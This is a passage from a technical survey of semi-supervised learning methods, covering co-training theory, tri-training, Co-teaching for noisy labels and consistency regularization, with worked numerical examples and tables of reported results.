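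Co-regularization therefore doesn't turn an early mistake into a permanent training label. But it can pull the more reliable classifier toward the less reliable one, because the penalty doesn't depend on reliability. Only the loss on labeled examples counteracts this.

Collins and Singer had already suggested training two probabilistic classifiers to minimize the distance between their predictions. Their second algorithm, CoBoost, combines this idea with pseudo-labels. It builds each classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules and tries to minimize a quantity Z, which satisfies

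e₁ + e₂ + 2d ≤ Z

Here e₁ and e₂ are the numbers of labeled examples that the first and second classifiers get wrong, and d is the number of unlabeled examples on which they disagree. To reduce Z, CoBoost holds one classifier fixed, uses the fixed classifier's answers as temporary labels, and adds a rule to the other classifier. The two then swap roles. CoBoost reached 91.1% accuracy on the names, about the same as the version of co-training described above.

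An earlier attempt with CoBoost had failed. One context feature recorded which of two grammatical constructions a name appeared in. Every name therefore had a value for this feature, but it was a poor guide to the type of name. CoBoost picked the feature early and could then label every example. The two classifiers ended up agreeing almost perfectly by giving nearly all names the same label. Collins and Singer removed the feature and made the algorithm choose rules for people, organizations and locations in turn so that no class could dominate.

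## How independent must the two views be?

CoBoost's early failure showed that two classifiers can agree almost perfectly and still be wrong. Agreement indicates accuracy only under certain assumptions about how the two views are related. Blum and Mitchell's theorem assumed that the views are conditionally independent given the true label, meaning that the label accounts for any correlation between them. Later theorists proved results under weaker conditions on the data, but often needed stronger assumptions about the learners.

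### Measuring error without labels

Suppose that the page-text classifier is wrong on a share e₁ of course pages and the link-text classifier on a share e₂. With two classes, the classifiers disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other right. If the views are conditionally independent, so are the errors, which gives

disagreement = e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁) = e₁ + e₂(1 − 2e₁)

If e₁ is at most one half, the last term can't be negative, so the disagreement is at least e₁. By the same argument, it is at least e₂ if e₂ is at most one half. For example, classifiers with error rates of 10% and 20% disagree on 26% of course pages. If two classifiers are each right on more than half of course pages and disagree on only 2% of them, neither can be wrong on more than 2%.

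A learner without labels can't pick out the course pages to measure this. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, solved the problem by using one classifier's predictions in place of the true class. Among the pages that the link-text classifier labels as course pages, let d be the share that the page-text classifier labels differently. Then, with high probability,

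page-text error on course pages ≤ (d + s) / (1 − 2d − 2s)

where s is an allowance for sampling error. The denominator has to be positive, and so does the matching one for the other class. With d = 0.05 and s = 0.02, the bound is 0.07/0.86, or about 8%.

The denominator is a lower limit on how often the link-text classifier is right when it predicts "course page". Independence means that, on the pages where it is right, the page-text classifier makes mistakes at its usual rate for course pages. The disagreement is therefore at least this error rate times the denominator, and dividing by the denominator gives the bound. The allowance s shrinks with more unlabeled pages and grows with more complicated rules. Since the bound holds for every pair of rules at once, a learner can search many pairs for one that agrees closely and still rely on the bound.

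The theorem also covers classifiers that sometimes give no answer. Suppose a classifier rarely answers but is right whenever it does. If it had to guess on the remaining pages, its overall error rate would be close to 50%, and a bound on that rate would be of little use. Dasgupta and colleagues can still show that the answers it does give are nearly always correct, which supports co-training only on confident predictions.

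Swapping "course page" and "other page" in both classifiers leaves their disagreement unchanged, so the bound holds only up to a permutation of the labels (a consistent renaming of the classes). Two classes have two permutations, and ten have more than 3.6 million. The learner needs a small labeled set to determine which permutation it has found.

Blum and Mitchell point out that, under conditional independence, four labelings are compatible with the unlabeled data. The graph of page texts and link texts then has two components, one per class, and each can take either label. The four labelings are the true one, its negation, all positive, and all negative. The bound excludes the last two because it requires examples of both predicted classes.

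Dasgupta and colleagues give one reason to expect a phrase and its context to be independent given the phrase's category. In a simple probabilistic grammar, the category separately determines the probability of each phrase and of each context. Real text doesn't follow such a grammar exactly, and they describe the assumption as at best approximately true in practice.

### Weak dependence

Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, relaxed conditional independence to a condition called weak dependence. Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, state it for the positive class, here the course pages. For every set S₁ of page texts and every set S₂ of link texts,

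Pr(S₂ | S₁) ≥ α Pr(S₂)

for some fixed α above 0. Suppose that α is 0.5 and that 10% of course pages have links reading "CS 101". Then among the course pages with any given kind of text, at least 5% must have such links. Under independence, the share would be exactly 10%.

A single round of training is still enough under this condition. Suppose the page-text classifier confidently recognizes 0.1% of course pages, and a link-text classifier trains on those pages until it misses just 1% of them. By weak dependence, the links it misses can belong to at most 1%/0.5, or 2%, of all course pages. The link-text classifier therefore recognizes at least 98% of course pages after one round.

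Such a leap would be remarkable on real web pages, which suggests that weak dependence is still a strong condition. It requires every kind of course page text to occur at least sometimes with every kind of course link text. If links reading "databases" never lead to pages about computer graphics, weak dependence fails for every α.

### Confidence that spreads step by step

Balcan and colleagues proposed a weaker condition, expansion, under which confidence only has to spread a little in each round. At any point in co-training, both learners are confident about some course pages, exactly one is confident about others, and neither is confident about the rest. The course pages are ε-expanding if, whatever page texts and link texts the learners are confident about,

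Pr(exactly one) ≥ ε × min[ Pr(both), Pr(neither) ]

One learner can teach the other only on pages where exactly one of them is confident. Suppose ε is 0.1, both learners are confident about 20% of course pages, and there is a larger share about which neither is confident. The condition then guarantees that exactly one learner is confident about at least another 2% of course pages, so one can still teach the other.

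Balcan and colleagues illustrate this with page texts that fall into clusters of equal size, and link texts that do the same. Every cluster belongs to a single class, and each text cluster occurs with only three link clusters. The learners give everything in a cluster the same label, so one labeled page is enough to label its whole text cluster, and the links to those pages spread the label to three link clusters. If each link cluster also occurs with three text clusters, it can spread the label to at most two new text clusters, for a total of up to seven. A second round can raise the total to 31.

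Weak dependence fails here because most text clusters never occur with most link clusters. Whether expansion holds depends on the pattern of connections. If three text clusters occurred only with the same three link clusters, a label would spread only within that group, and the learner would need a separate label for every such group. An expander graph is a network in which any set of clusters with up to half of the connections has many connections leading out of it. A random pattern with three connections per cluster has this property with high probability.

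Co-training needs repeated rounds under expansion, as it does in practice. Let ρ be the share of course pages about which at least one learner is confident at the start, and let t be the target error rate. The number of rounds needed is at most proportional to

(1/ε) × log(1/t) + (1/ε) × (1/ρ)

With ε = 0.1, t = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, the two terms are about 46 and 200. The second term could be just (1/ε) × log(1/ρ), or about 30 here, because in the proof the share of pages about which both learners are confident grows by at least a fixed factor per round until it passes one half.

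This condition on the data is weaker, but the theorem also requires learners that are never confident and wrong. They train only on positive examples and must output a set that contains no negative ones. Some simple kinds of rule allow this. For example, if the course pages fill a rectangle in a plane, a learner can draw the smallest rectangle around the course pages it has seen, which never extends beyond the true one. Naive Bayes, which Blum and Mitchell used, doesn't guarantee this, so a wrong label can spread from cluster to cluster just as a correct one does.

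Only the positive class has to expand. This suits tasks where the positive examples are documents about one topic and the negative examples are about everything else.

### A path to a labeled example

Expansion is a slightly stronger condition than co-training needs, because it must hold for every possible pair of confident sets, including pairs that would never arise during training. Wang and Zhou gave a necessary and sufficient condition in *A New Analysis of Co-Training* and returned to it in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017). They treat co-training as label propagation, in which labels spread along connections between similar examples.

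Each view has its own network. The text network connects two pages if a learner using only their text would copy a label from one to the other, and the link network does the same for link text. Suppose connected pages always have the same true label. Co-training then labels every page correctly if and only if each unlabeled page has a path to a labeled page, where the path can use connections from both networks.

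For example, suppose the text network connects page A to B and page C to D, and the link network connects B to C. Only A has a label. The text learner labels B, the link learner uses B to label C, and the text learner then uses C to label D. Neither learner could have labeled D alone. A fifth page with no connections would never receive a label.

Wang and Zhou show that conditional independence, weak dependence and expansion each imply that the labels keep spreading in this way. Their own condition is weaker than expansion. It requires only that, until both learners have labeled every page, there is at least one page that only one of them has labeled.

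If some connections join pages of different classes, a path is still necessary but no longer sufficient. Each page must also receive more weight from correct labels than from incorrect ones. A researcher can look for paths before training begins, but comparing the weights requires the true labels. Wang and Zhou also take the networks as given and don't address how to build ones that mostly connect pages of the same class. Building them may be the harder problem for someone deciding whether to use co-training.

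### Views that are not sufficient

All these results assume that either view is enough to determine the label. Blum and Mitchell's web-page experiment cast doubt on this for link text, and Wang and Zhou analyze what co-training can do without it. For each example, let φ be the probability that the example is positive given one of its views. The insufficiency of that view is

insufficiency = 1 − average of |2φ − 1|

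Suppose that link text determines the label for 90% of pages, and that links to the other 10% read only "click here", where φ = 0.5. The insufficiency is then 0.1. Even the best link-text classifier can only guess on the "click here" pages, so it gets half of them wrong, which is 5% of all pages. Insufficiency is always twice the lowest possible error rate.

Two insufficient views can compensate for each other if each classifier labels only the examples it is confident about. Wang and Zhou's version of co-training uses a confidence threshold to enforce this. If at least one classifier is confident about each unlabeled example, and the confident predictions are correct, both classifiers end up close to the best possible for their views.

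The two learners don't have to be confident about every page at the start, because the thresholds can fall as the classifiers improve. With 12 labeled pages out of 1,000, the theorem requires that more than about 22% of the unlabeled pages have at least one confident learner. Two learners that are each confident about 18% of the pages can meet this requirement if their confident sets overlap on less than 14% of the pages. If they are confident about exactly the same pages, they cover only 18% together and fall short.

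The theorem rests on several strong assumptions. Any classifier with nearly the lowest possible error rate must also give nearly the same output as the best classifier on every example. Whenever a view gives strong evidence about an example, the best classifier for that view must be right. These assumptions rule out confident mistakes, much as Balcan and colleagues do by restricting the learners. Without the assumption about strong evidence, Wang and Zhou can guarantee only an error rate close to the share of pages on which at least one of the two best classifiers is wrong. If each is wrong on a different 5% of pages, that share is 10%, double either classifier's own error rate.

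Views with different gaps are also a problem for co-regularization, which penalizes disagreement directly. If the text is uninformative on some pages and the links are uninformative on others, the best classifiers for the two views will sometimes disagree. Wang and Zhou prove that another pair of classifiers that fits the labeled pages equally well but agrees more often can have an equal or lower training loss. Co-regularization may therefore select that pair even with a very large number of unlabeled pages. Wang and Zhou conclude that co-training is the better choice for such views. But the comparison is uneven, because their guarantee for co-training assumes there are no confident mistakes, while their result on co-regularization does not.

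### Two copies of the same view

Blum and Mitchell mention that unlabeled data may be useless when the two views are identical. Suppose the links to each page repeat its full text. Any rule applied to both copies then gives the same answer twice, even one that labels pages by whether they have an even number of words. With 1,000 different texts, all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labelings are compatible, instead of four.

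If the two views are copies of the same text, sufficiency can hold, because each copy may be enough to determine the label. Conditional independence fails because, even among course pages, the text of a page determines the text of its links. Weak dependence fails for every α because two different texts never occur together. Expansion fails because both learners can be confident about exactly the same pages, so neither can label new pages for the other.

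Wang and Zhou's condition can still hold, because the combined network is the same as the network for one copy. If that network has a path from every page to a correct label, co-training succeeds, but so would a single learner training on its own predictions.

Two views can be nearly identical and still satisfy expansion. In an example from Balcan and colleagues, each view is a list of d numbers, and the positive examples fill a box-shaped region. The second list copies the first except for one randomly chosen number, which gets a new random value within the region. Weak dependence fails, but expansion holds with ε proportional to 1/d. Co-training can therefore work in theory even if 99 of 100 numbers match, although the bound on the number of rounds grows in proportion to d.

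### Two views that share a misleading feature

Two different views can also lead both classifiers to make the same mistakes. For example, a set of 1,000 pages might contain 500 course pages and 100 pages about seminar series. The word "schedule" appears in many of the course pages, all of the seminar pages and the links to those pages, but in none of the other 400 pages. Both classifiers learn that "schedule" indicates a course page. They mislabel all 100 seminar pages and get everything else right, so they never disagree even though each is wrong on 10% of the pages.

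Each classifier is wrong on 20% of the 500 pages that aren't course pages. If the errors were independent, the classifiers would disagree on 32% of those pages, or 160, and the problem would be obvious. But among these 500 pages, the presence of "schedule" in the text raises the probability of "schedule" in the links from 20% to 100%. This violates conditional independence, so the disagreement bound doesn't apply. Using it anyway would make both classifiers appear almost perfect.

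The seminar pages and their links also contain the word "speaker", which appears on no other page, so either view is enough to classify them correctly. But the seminar pages share no text or link text with the other pages, so they form a third component of the graph. That makes eight compatible labelings instead of four. The correct labeling and the one the classifiers learned both have zero disagreement, and adding more unlabeled pages can't show which is right.

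Expansion doesn't prevent this error. Balcan and colleagues define expansion only over the course pages, which can satisfy it fully. Their theorem still doesn't apply, because the learners are confident and wrong about the seminar pages. Wang and Zhou's condition doesn't prevent the error either, for a similar reason. Every seminar page may have a path to a labeled course page through the word "schedule", but the labels that reach it this way are wrong.

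If the word "speaker" were absent, and nothing else set the seminar pages apart, even the best classifiers could make these mistakes. Suppose that 300 course pages include "schedule" in both views. Then 75% of the pages with that word are course pages, so the best classifier for either view labels all 400 as course pages. The two classifiers agree on every page, and both mislabel the same 100 seminar pages.

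Labeled examples can reveal shared errors. In a random sample of 100 pages that aren't course pages, two classifiers with independent 20% error rates would both be wrong on about 4 pages. In this example, both would be wrong on about 20. But a learner that starts with only 12 randomly chosen labeled pages has a 28% chance of having no seminar page among them, in which case its labeled data contain no evidence of the mistake.

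## What if there is only one view?

Most data don't come with two natural views. A photograph, for instance, has nothing like the links that point to a web page. But co-training works because its two classifiers make different mistakes, and even classifiers that receive the same features can do that if they use different algorithms or train on different labeled examples.

### Different algorithms

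Goldman and Zhou (2000), in *Enhancing Supervised Learning with Unlabeled Data*, trained two different algorithms on all the features and had each one label examples for the other. Their method requires each classifier to divide the examples into groups that it treats alike, such as the examples that reach the same leaf of a decision tree. They can then use cross-validation on the labeled examples to estimate how reliable a classifier is and decide whether to pass on its labels.

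Democratic co-learning, which Yan Zhou and Sally Goldman introduced in 2004, uses three or more learning algorithms and a vote. If most of the classifiers give an unlabeled example the same label, the classifiers that disagree receive that label as a pseudo-label. Each vote counts in proportion to the classifier's estimated accuracy, so a few accurate classifiers can outweigh a larger number of poor ones.

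In *Tri-training*, Zhou and Li (2005) object that Goldman and Zhou's method depends on frequent cross-validation. Cross-validation takes a lot of computing time, and its estimates are unreliable when there are few labeled examples, which is when semi-supervised learning is most useful.

### Tri-training

Zhou and Li's method, tri-training, trains three classifiers with the same algorithm. Each starts from a different bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement from the labeled examples until it is as large as the original set. Such a sample contains about 63% of the examples, some of them more than once. When two classifiers agree on the label of an unlabeled example, the third receives that label as a pseudo-label. Each classifier takes a turn as the third and retrains on the full labeled set plus its pseudo-labels. The final prediction is a majority vote.

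Tri-training uses agreement between two classifiers instead of a confidence score, so it works even with algorithms that don't output probabilities. It discards the pseudo-labels after each round and returns all the unlabeled examples to the pool, so a later round can correct an early mistake.

Two classifiers can agree and both be wrong, so Zhou and Li limit how many pseudo-labels a classifier may accept. They start from a result by Angluin and Laird about learning from labels with random errors. If a classifier trains on m labels and a share η of them is wrong, the guarantee on its accuracy improves as this quantity grows:

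m(1 − 2η)²

By this measure, 1,000 labels of which 10% are wrong are worth 640 correct ones, and labels of which half are wrong are worth nothing. To make the quantity grow from one round to the next, Zhou and Li require each new batch of pseudo-labels to be larger than the last but to contain fewer wrong labels:

eₜ × nₜ < eₜ₋₁ × nₜ₋₁

where nₜ is the number of pseudo-labels in round t and eₜ is their estimated error rate.

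Suppose a classifier received 100 pseudo-labels with an estimated error rate of 20%, so about 20 were wrong. If the error rate falls to 10%, the next batch must have more than 100 pseudo-labels but fewer than 200, because 200 would again include about 20 wrong ones. If the other two classifiers agree on 500 examples, the algorithm keeps a random 199. If the error rate stays at 20%, any larger batch would include more wrong labels, so the classifier doesn't change. Training ends when none of the three classifiers changes.

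The rule is stricter than the formula requires. With 50 labeled examples, the first batch gives a value of about 81 and the batch of 199 gives about 176, but accepting all 500 would give about 368. Some caution is reasonable, though, because the error rate is only an estimate. The algorithm takes the labeled examples on which two classifiers agree and calculates the share that both get wrong. The classifiers trained on many of these same examples, so the estimate tends to be too low.

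*Teacher-Student Learning Paradigm for Tri-training* (2019) notes that the estimate also assumes the unlabeled examples resemble the labeled ones, and that on large datasets tri-training may add few examples and stop too early. *Revisiting Tri-training of Dependency Parsers* (Wagner and Foster, 2021) describes a 2012 study by Guo and Li that changed the acceptance rule and the error estimate. The better of its two versions improved results in 29 of 33 test cases.

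Angluin and Laird's result also assumes that labeling errors occur independently across examples. If two classifiers both mistake seminar pages for course pages because of the word "schedule", the wrong labels they pass to the third classifier follow a pattern. The third classifier is then likely to learn that pattern, no matter how small a share of the batch those pages make up.

### Labeling only where the third classifier disagrees

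If all three classifiers agree on an example, a pseudo-label for it adds little. Tri-training with disagreement therefore passes a label to the third classifier only when the other two agree and the third predicts something else. Wagner and Foster trace the idea to work on Chinese text by Chen and colleagues in 2006. Søgaard proposed it again and named it in *Simple semi-supervised training of part-of-speech taggers* (2010).

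An existing program marked each word in *Wall Street Journal* articles as a noun, a verb and so on, and was right on 97.15% of words. Søgaard trained classifiers to correct its output, using 44,472 labeled words and about 1.17 million unlabeled ones. Ordinary tri-training, without Zhou and Li's limit on new labels, used all the unlabeled words and reached 97.27%. Tri-training with disagreement also reached 97.27%, but added an average of at most 173 words per classifier in any round. Self-training reached 97.26%, so having three classifiers contributed almost nothing to accuracy here.

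Three classifiers made more of a difference in a later comparison by Ruder and Plank (2018), in *Strong Baselines for Neural Semi-supervised Learning under Domain Shift*. They trained neural networks on labeled text of one kind and unlabeled text of another, then tested them on the second kind. One task was to tell positive from negative product reviews, for example by learning from book reviews and classifying reviews of kitchen equipment. The other was to tag words in emails, weblogs and other web text after training on newspaper articles. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

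| Method | Reviews | Tagging, 10% of labels | Tagging, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled data only | 76.14 | 89.14 | 90.80 |
| Self-training | 77.35 | 89.09 | not reported |
| Tri-training | 79.05 | 89.56 | 91.16 |
| Tri-training with disagreement | 77.58 | 89.70 | 91.01 |
| Multi-task tri-training | 79.15 | 89.21 | 90.71 |

Tri-training with disagreement was slightly better than ordinary tri-training only for tagging with few labels. On reviews it was barely better than self-training. Ruder and Plank's own variant, multi-task tri-training, uses a single network with three output layers that share the rest of the network. A penalty pushes two of the output layers to rely on different features, since three identical layers would amount to self-training. Multi-task tri-training trained five to six times faster than ordinary tri-training, but it was more accurate only on reviews.

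Ruder and Plank also looked at words that appeared in the labeled articles but needed a tag in the web text that they had never had in those articles. In all five kinds of web text, tri-training was slightly worse on these words than training on labeled data alone, as one would expect if the taggers shared errors. All three learned from the same articles, so they probably agreed on the familiar tag, and their agreement then reinforced it.

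By 2021, learning word representations from unlabeled text was a stronger method than tri-training. Wagner and Foster compared the two by training programs to analyze the grammar of sentences in four languages, with about 20,000 labeled words in each. Representations that a network had learned from large amounts of unlabeled text improved accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points more than tri-training did. The best program in every language used both methods.

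### How much disagreement is enough?

Wang and Zhou give one explanation that covers both separate views and different algorithms. They analyze two classifiers that train on the labeled examples and then label randomly chosen examples for each other. Because the examples are chosen at random, the analysis doesn't depend on whether confidence scores are reliable.

Let e₁ and e₂ be the classifiers' initial error rates, and let d be their initial disagreement. The second classifier can help the first only on examples where they disagree. Some of those disagreements are the second classifier's own mistakes, which account for at most e₂. The difference d − e₂ is therefore a cautious estimate of how much useful information it has to offer. Wang and Zhou's theorem can guarantee that both classifiers improve in the first round only if

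d > e₁ + e₂/2 and d > e₂ + e₁/2

If both error rates are 20%, the classifiers must disagree on more than 30% of examples. With two classes, the disagreement is e₁ + e₂ minus twice the share of examples that both get wrong, so they must both be wrong on fewer than 5% of examples. That is close to the 4% expected if their errors were independent. If both error rates are 30%, even independent errors aren't enough, because they produce a disagreement of 42% and the condition requires more than 45%. Classifiers that don't meet the condition may still improve, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

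Wang and Zhou compare pairs of classifiers with the same error rates. The pair that disagrees more has fewer mistakes in common and can gain more from exchanging labels. This is compatible with Dasgupta and colleagues' use of low disagreement as a sign of low error, because Wang and Zhou hold the error rates fixed.

Wang and Zhou also prove that large disagreement is possible with a single view. For any two error rates e₁ and e₂ below one half, there exist two classifiers that have those error rates and disagree on a fraction e₁ + e₂ of the examples. The result doesn't guarantee that any two practical algorithms would find such classifiers, so someone using the method still has to measure the disagreement on unlabeled data.

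The improvement doesn't last. Wang and Zhou prove that, after enough rounds, the classifiers and the level of disagreement between them stop changing. By then, each has trained on so many of the other's labels that the two are nearly alike, and the process becomes self-training. Even when the views are conditionally independent, improvement is guaranteed only down to a certain error rate, which is about 6% for two classifiers that start at 10%. This guarantee is weaker than the one in Blum and Mitchell's theorem because Wang and Zhou's analysis is more general.

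Their experiments fit this account. On Blum and Mitchell's web pages, with only 12 labels, disagreement between the two classifiers rose for a few rounds while both were still learning the basics, and then fell. In another test, which used only the text of the pages, a support vector machine improved more when paired with naive Bayes, which disagreed with it more often, than with a neural network.

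### Two networks and wrong labels

Researchers used the same idea for a different problem, in which every training example has a label but many labels are wrong. Such noisy labels are common when they come from web searches or hurried annotators. A large neural network can memorize every wrong label and then perform badly on new examples.

In Decoupling (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2017), two networks with the same design start from different random weights. Both process each batch, but they update only on the examples where their predictions differ. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) found in *Co-teaching* that this does little to avoid wrong labels. If labels are wrong at random, wrong labels are about as common among the examples where the networks disagree as anywhere else.

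Co-teaching, the method that Han and colleagues proposed instead, also trains two networks from different starting weights. For each batch:

1. Each network calculates its loss on every example, using the given labels.
2. Each network selects the examples with the lowest loss.
3. Each network updates on the examples that the other one selected.

Each network trains on the examples the other selects, whereas in co-training the models exchange labels. Ideally, the two networks let different wrong labels through, so neither repeatedly trains on its own selection errors. At first, they keep the whole batch. The share they drop rises steadily over the first ten passes through the data until it equals the noise rate, the share of labels that are wrong. With 45% noise, each network then keeps 55% of every batch.

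Han and colleagues tested Co-teaching by corrupting the labels of three image datasets. MNIST has handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. In symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. In pair noise, all the wrong labels for a class come from one other class, which imitates annotators who confuse similar things. The table shows percentage accuracy on correctly labeled test images. "One network" is a simple form of MentorNet, an earlier method, in which a network trains on its own low-loss examples.

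| Images and noise | All labels | Decoupling | One network | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 45% pair | 56.5 | 58.0 | 80.9 | 87.6 |
| MNIST, 50% symmetric | 66.1 | 81.2 | 90.1 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 45% pair | 49.5 | 48.8 | 58.1 | 72.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 48.9 | 51.5 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 45% pair | 32.0 | 26.1 | 31.6 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 25.2 | 25.8 | 39.0 | 41.4 |

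With symmetric noise, most of the improvement came from selecting low-loss examples, and the second network added only one to three percentage points. It mattered more with pair noise, especially on CIFAR-10, where it added more than 14 points.

These results also depended on knowing the noise rate, which Han and colleagues gave to the algorithm. They suggest estimating it from a validation set when it is unknown. On MNIST with 45% pair noise, dropping only half as many examples as the noise rate implied reduced accuracy from 87.6% to 66.7%. Dropping 25% more raised it to 97.9%, and dropping 50% more lowered it to 69.5%. A user who didn't know the noise rate could therefore get much lower accuracy than the table shows.

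Co-teaching also has the problem that Wang and Zhou describe. Its two networks gradually become alike and select much the same examples, as if there were only one network. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, therefore combined Co-teaching with Decoupling. In their method, Co-teaching+, the networks first discard the examples on which their predictions agree. Each then selects low-loss examples from the rest for the other to train on. In a test on MNIST, this kept the networks more different from each other than Co-teaching did.

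The results were mixed on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes. With 50% symmetric noise, Co-teaching+ raised accuracy from Co-teaching's 37.1% to 41.2%. With 45% pair noise, it lowered accuracy from 27.4% to 26.5%, barely above the 26.1% from training on all the labels. On this collection, Yu and colleagues also had to train with ordinary Co-teaching for the first half of the run before discarding the examples on which the networks agreed. Keeping the networks different is therefore not always worth the loss of those examples.

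### When does low loss mean a correct label?

Neural networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorize exceptions. Early in training, a network might give a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.02 for "truck". The loss is 0.22 if the label is "cat" and 3.91 if someone has mislabeled the photograph as "truck". Selecting low-loss examples would keep the first label and drop the second. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the test accuracy of networks trained on all the labels rose and then fell, which fits this account.

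Selecting examples by their low loss no longer works once a network has memorized the wrong labels, because examples with those labels then have low loss too. To prevent this memorization, Co-teaching drops more examples as training goes on.

The type of noise also affects how well the loss separates correct labels from wrong ones. Suppose a network has learned only how often each label occurs with pictures of cats. With 50% symmetric noise and ten classes, it gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and each other class about 0.06, so the loss is 0.69 for a correct label and 2.89 for a wrong one. With 45% pair noise, where all the wrong labels are "dog", the losses are 0.60 and 0.80. Ordinary variation between pictures can easily hide this much smaller gap. If more than half of the cats had the label "dog", the wrong label would have the lower loss.

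A correct label can also have a high loss because the example is unusual. A hairless cat may look so unlike the other cats that a network gives "cat" a low probability. Dropping its photograph removes a correct label the network could have learned from, and a rare class may lose most of its examples this way.

Han and colleagues chose which labels to corrupt at random, regardless of what each image showed. Human labeling mistakes often depend on the content. If annotators labeled every seminar page as a course page, a network could learn that regular mistake as early as any correct pattern. Both networks in Co-teaching would then give the wrong labels a low loss and select them for each other. Co-teaching+ would skip those pages once the networks agreed on them, so the mistake would remain.

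## Why train a model to give the same answer when its input is perturbed?

Classifiers that exchange labels gain little from each other once they become alike. A single network can keep producing different predictions for the same image throughout training if each pass includes some randomness. For example, dropout might switch off a different set of hidden units, or the program might first shift the image by a few pixels. Two passes then give slightly different predictions. The image has only one correct label, so the difference is a sign of error.

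Consistency regularization adds this difference to the training loss. In its simplest form,

consistency loss = average of ‖p(x′) − p(x″)‖² over the unlabeled examples

where p(x′) and p(x″) are the predictions from two randomly perturbed passes over the same input x. The double bars with the exponent stand for the squared differences, summed over the classes. If one pass gives "cat" and "dog" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.7 and 0.3, the loss is 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. Co-regularization uses much the same penalty, but it compares two views instead of two perturbations.

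The earlier example of two clusters, one spread from 0 to 4 and the other from 6 to 10, shows how this can help. Suppose a perturbation can move a point up to 0.5 to the left or right. With the boundary at 3.5, any point between 3 and 4 can switch class, and these points make up an eighth of the data. As the boundary moves right, fewer points can switch. Once it lies between 4.5 and 5.5, none can, and the loss is zero. Smaller perturbations may not be enough. If they move points by at most 0.3, the same number of points can switch with the boundary at 3.5 as at 3.6, so moving it from one to the other doesn't reduce the loss.

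### Noise in the network and changes to the image

Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014) introduced this kind of penalty in *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles*. They call the full network the parent model and each randomly altered version of it, such as one with some units switched off, a child model. They train the children to give the same output so that the parent doesn't depend too heavily on any one unit, whereas ordinary ensembles benefit when their members make different mistakes.

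Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016), in *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, passed each image through the network four or five times and penalized the squared difference between every pair of predictions. On MNIST digits with 100 labels, this reduced the error rate from 5.44% to 0.76%. The images stayed the same, so the predictions varied only because of randomness inside the network.

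The Π-model, introduced in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Laine and Aila, 2016), uses just two passes. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error rate fell from 35.56% to 16.55% with dropout and random noise as the only perturbations. Adding flipped and shifted images lowered it to 12.36%. Ouali and colleagues point out that each target comes from a single pass and can change rapidly, which is why later methods average over many updates.

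Each perturbation relies on a different assumption about the task. Dropout can't change the correct label, because it doesn't alter the image. Adding noise to the pixels relies on nearly identical images sharing a label, which is a form of the smoothness assumption. Flipping an image relies on its mirror image having the same label, which is true of animals but not of digits. Laine and Aila therefore flipped the photographs in CIFAR-10 but not those in SVHN, a collection of house numbers.

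### Virtual adversarial training

A network can give stable answers under random noise and still change its answer when the pixels move slightly in one particular direction. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, search for that direction. They measure the difference between two predictions p and q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

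This is zero when the predictions are identical and positive otherwise. For each image x, the method looks for the change r*, of length at most ε, that makes KL(p(x), p(x + r)) as large as possible. The loss is

KL(p(x), p(x + r*))

with p(x) held fixed as the target. The search doesn't require a label, because it looks for the largest departure from the network's current prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

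An exact search would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues approximate it. The slope of the divergence is zero at the original image, where the two predictions are identical. The program therefore takes a tiny step in a random direction, calculates which way the divergence rises fastest from there, and scales that direction to length ε. Repeating the calculation made no real difference on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, where the error rate was 14.18% with one round and 14.25% with four.

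Choosing the direction of the perturbation, rather than using a random one, reduced the error rate from 18.56% to 14.87% with a smaller network on the same task. On MNIST with 100 labels, it reduced the error rate from 6.81% to 1.36%.

The method assumes that no change of length ε alters the correct label. It works for any input made of continuous numbers, but it requires choosing ε. The best value for CIFAR-10 produced nearly unrecognizable images. With larger values, training focused on making the network's answers stable for images that would never occur, and accuracy fell.

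### A classifier that always gives the same answer

A network that ignores its input has zero consistency loss, whether it gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 for every image or calls every image a cat with complete certainty. Laine and Aila raised the weight of the consistency loss slowly over the first 80 passes through the data, because otherwise the network easily got stuck in a "degenerate solution" that did not classify anything meaningfully.

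Both kinds of constant answer have a high loss on labeled examples. Giving all ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of log 10, or 2.30, on every labeled image. Always answering "cat" has an enormous loss on every labeled image of something else. But the labeled loss applies directly only to the labeled images. A flexible network could memorize 40 labeled images and give equal probabilities almost everywhere else, which would bring both the labeled loss and the consistency loss close to zero.

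Sharpened targets push the network away from giving every class the same probability. Sharpening raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature below 1, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. An even prediction stays even, but training amplifies any difference between the classes. Bachman and colleagues get a similar effect by comparing two child models with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy equals the divergence between the two predictions plus the entropy of one of them, so minimizing it also discourages even predictions. Sajjadi and colleagues add a second loss that favors a probability near 1 for one class and near 0 for the rest. This lowered their MNIST error rate further, to 0.55%.

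None of these additions penalizes a network for confidently classifying every image as a cat, so only the labeled images discourage this. They also do little to stop a network from merging two classes, such as by classifying every cat as a dog, when only a few labeled images show the difference.

### Heavier changes: UDA and MixMatch

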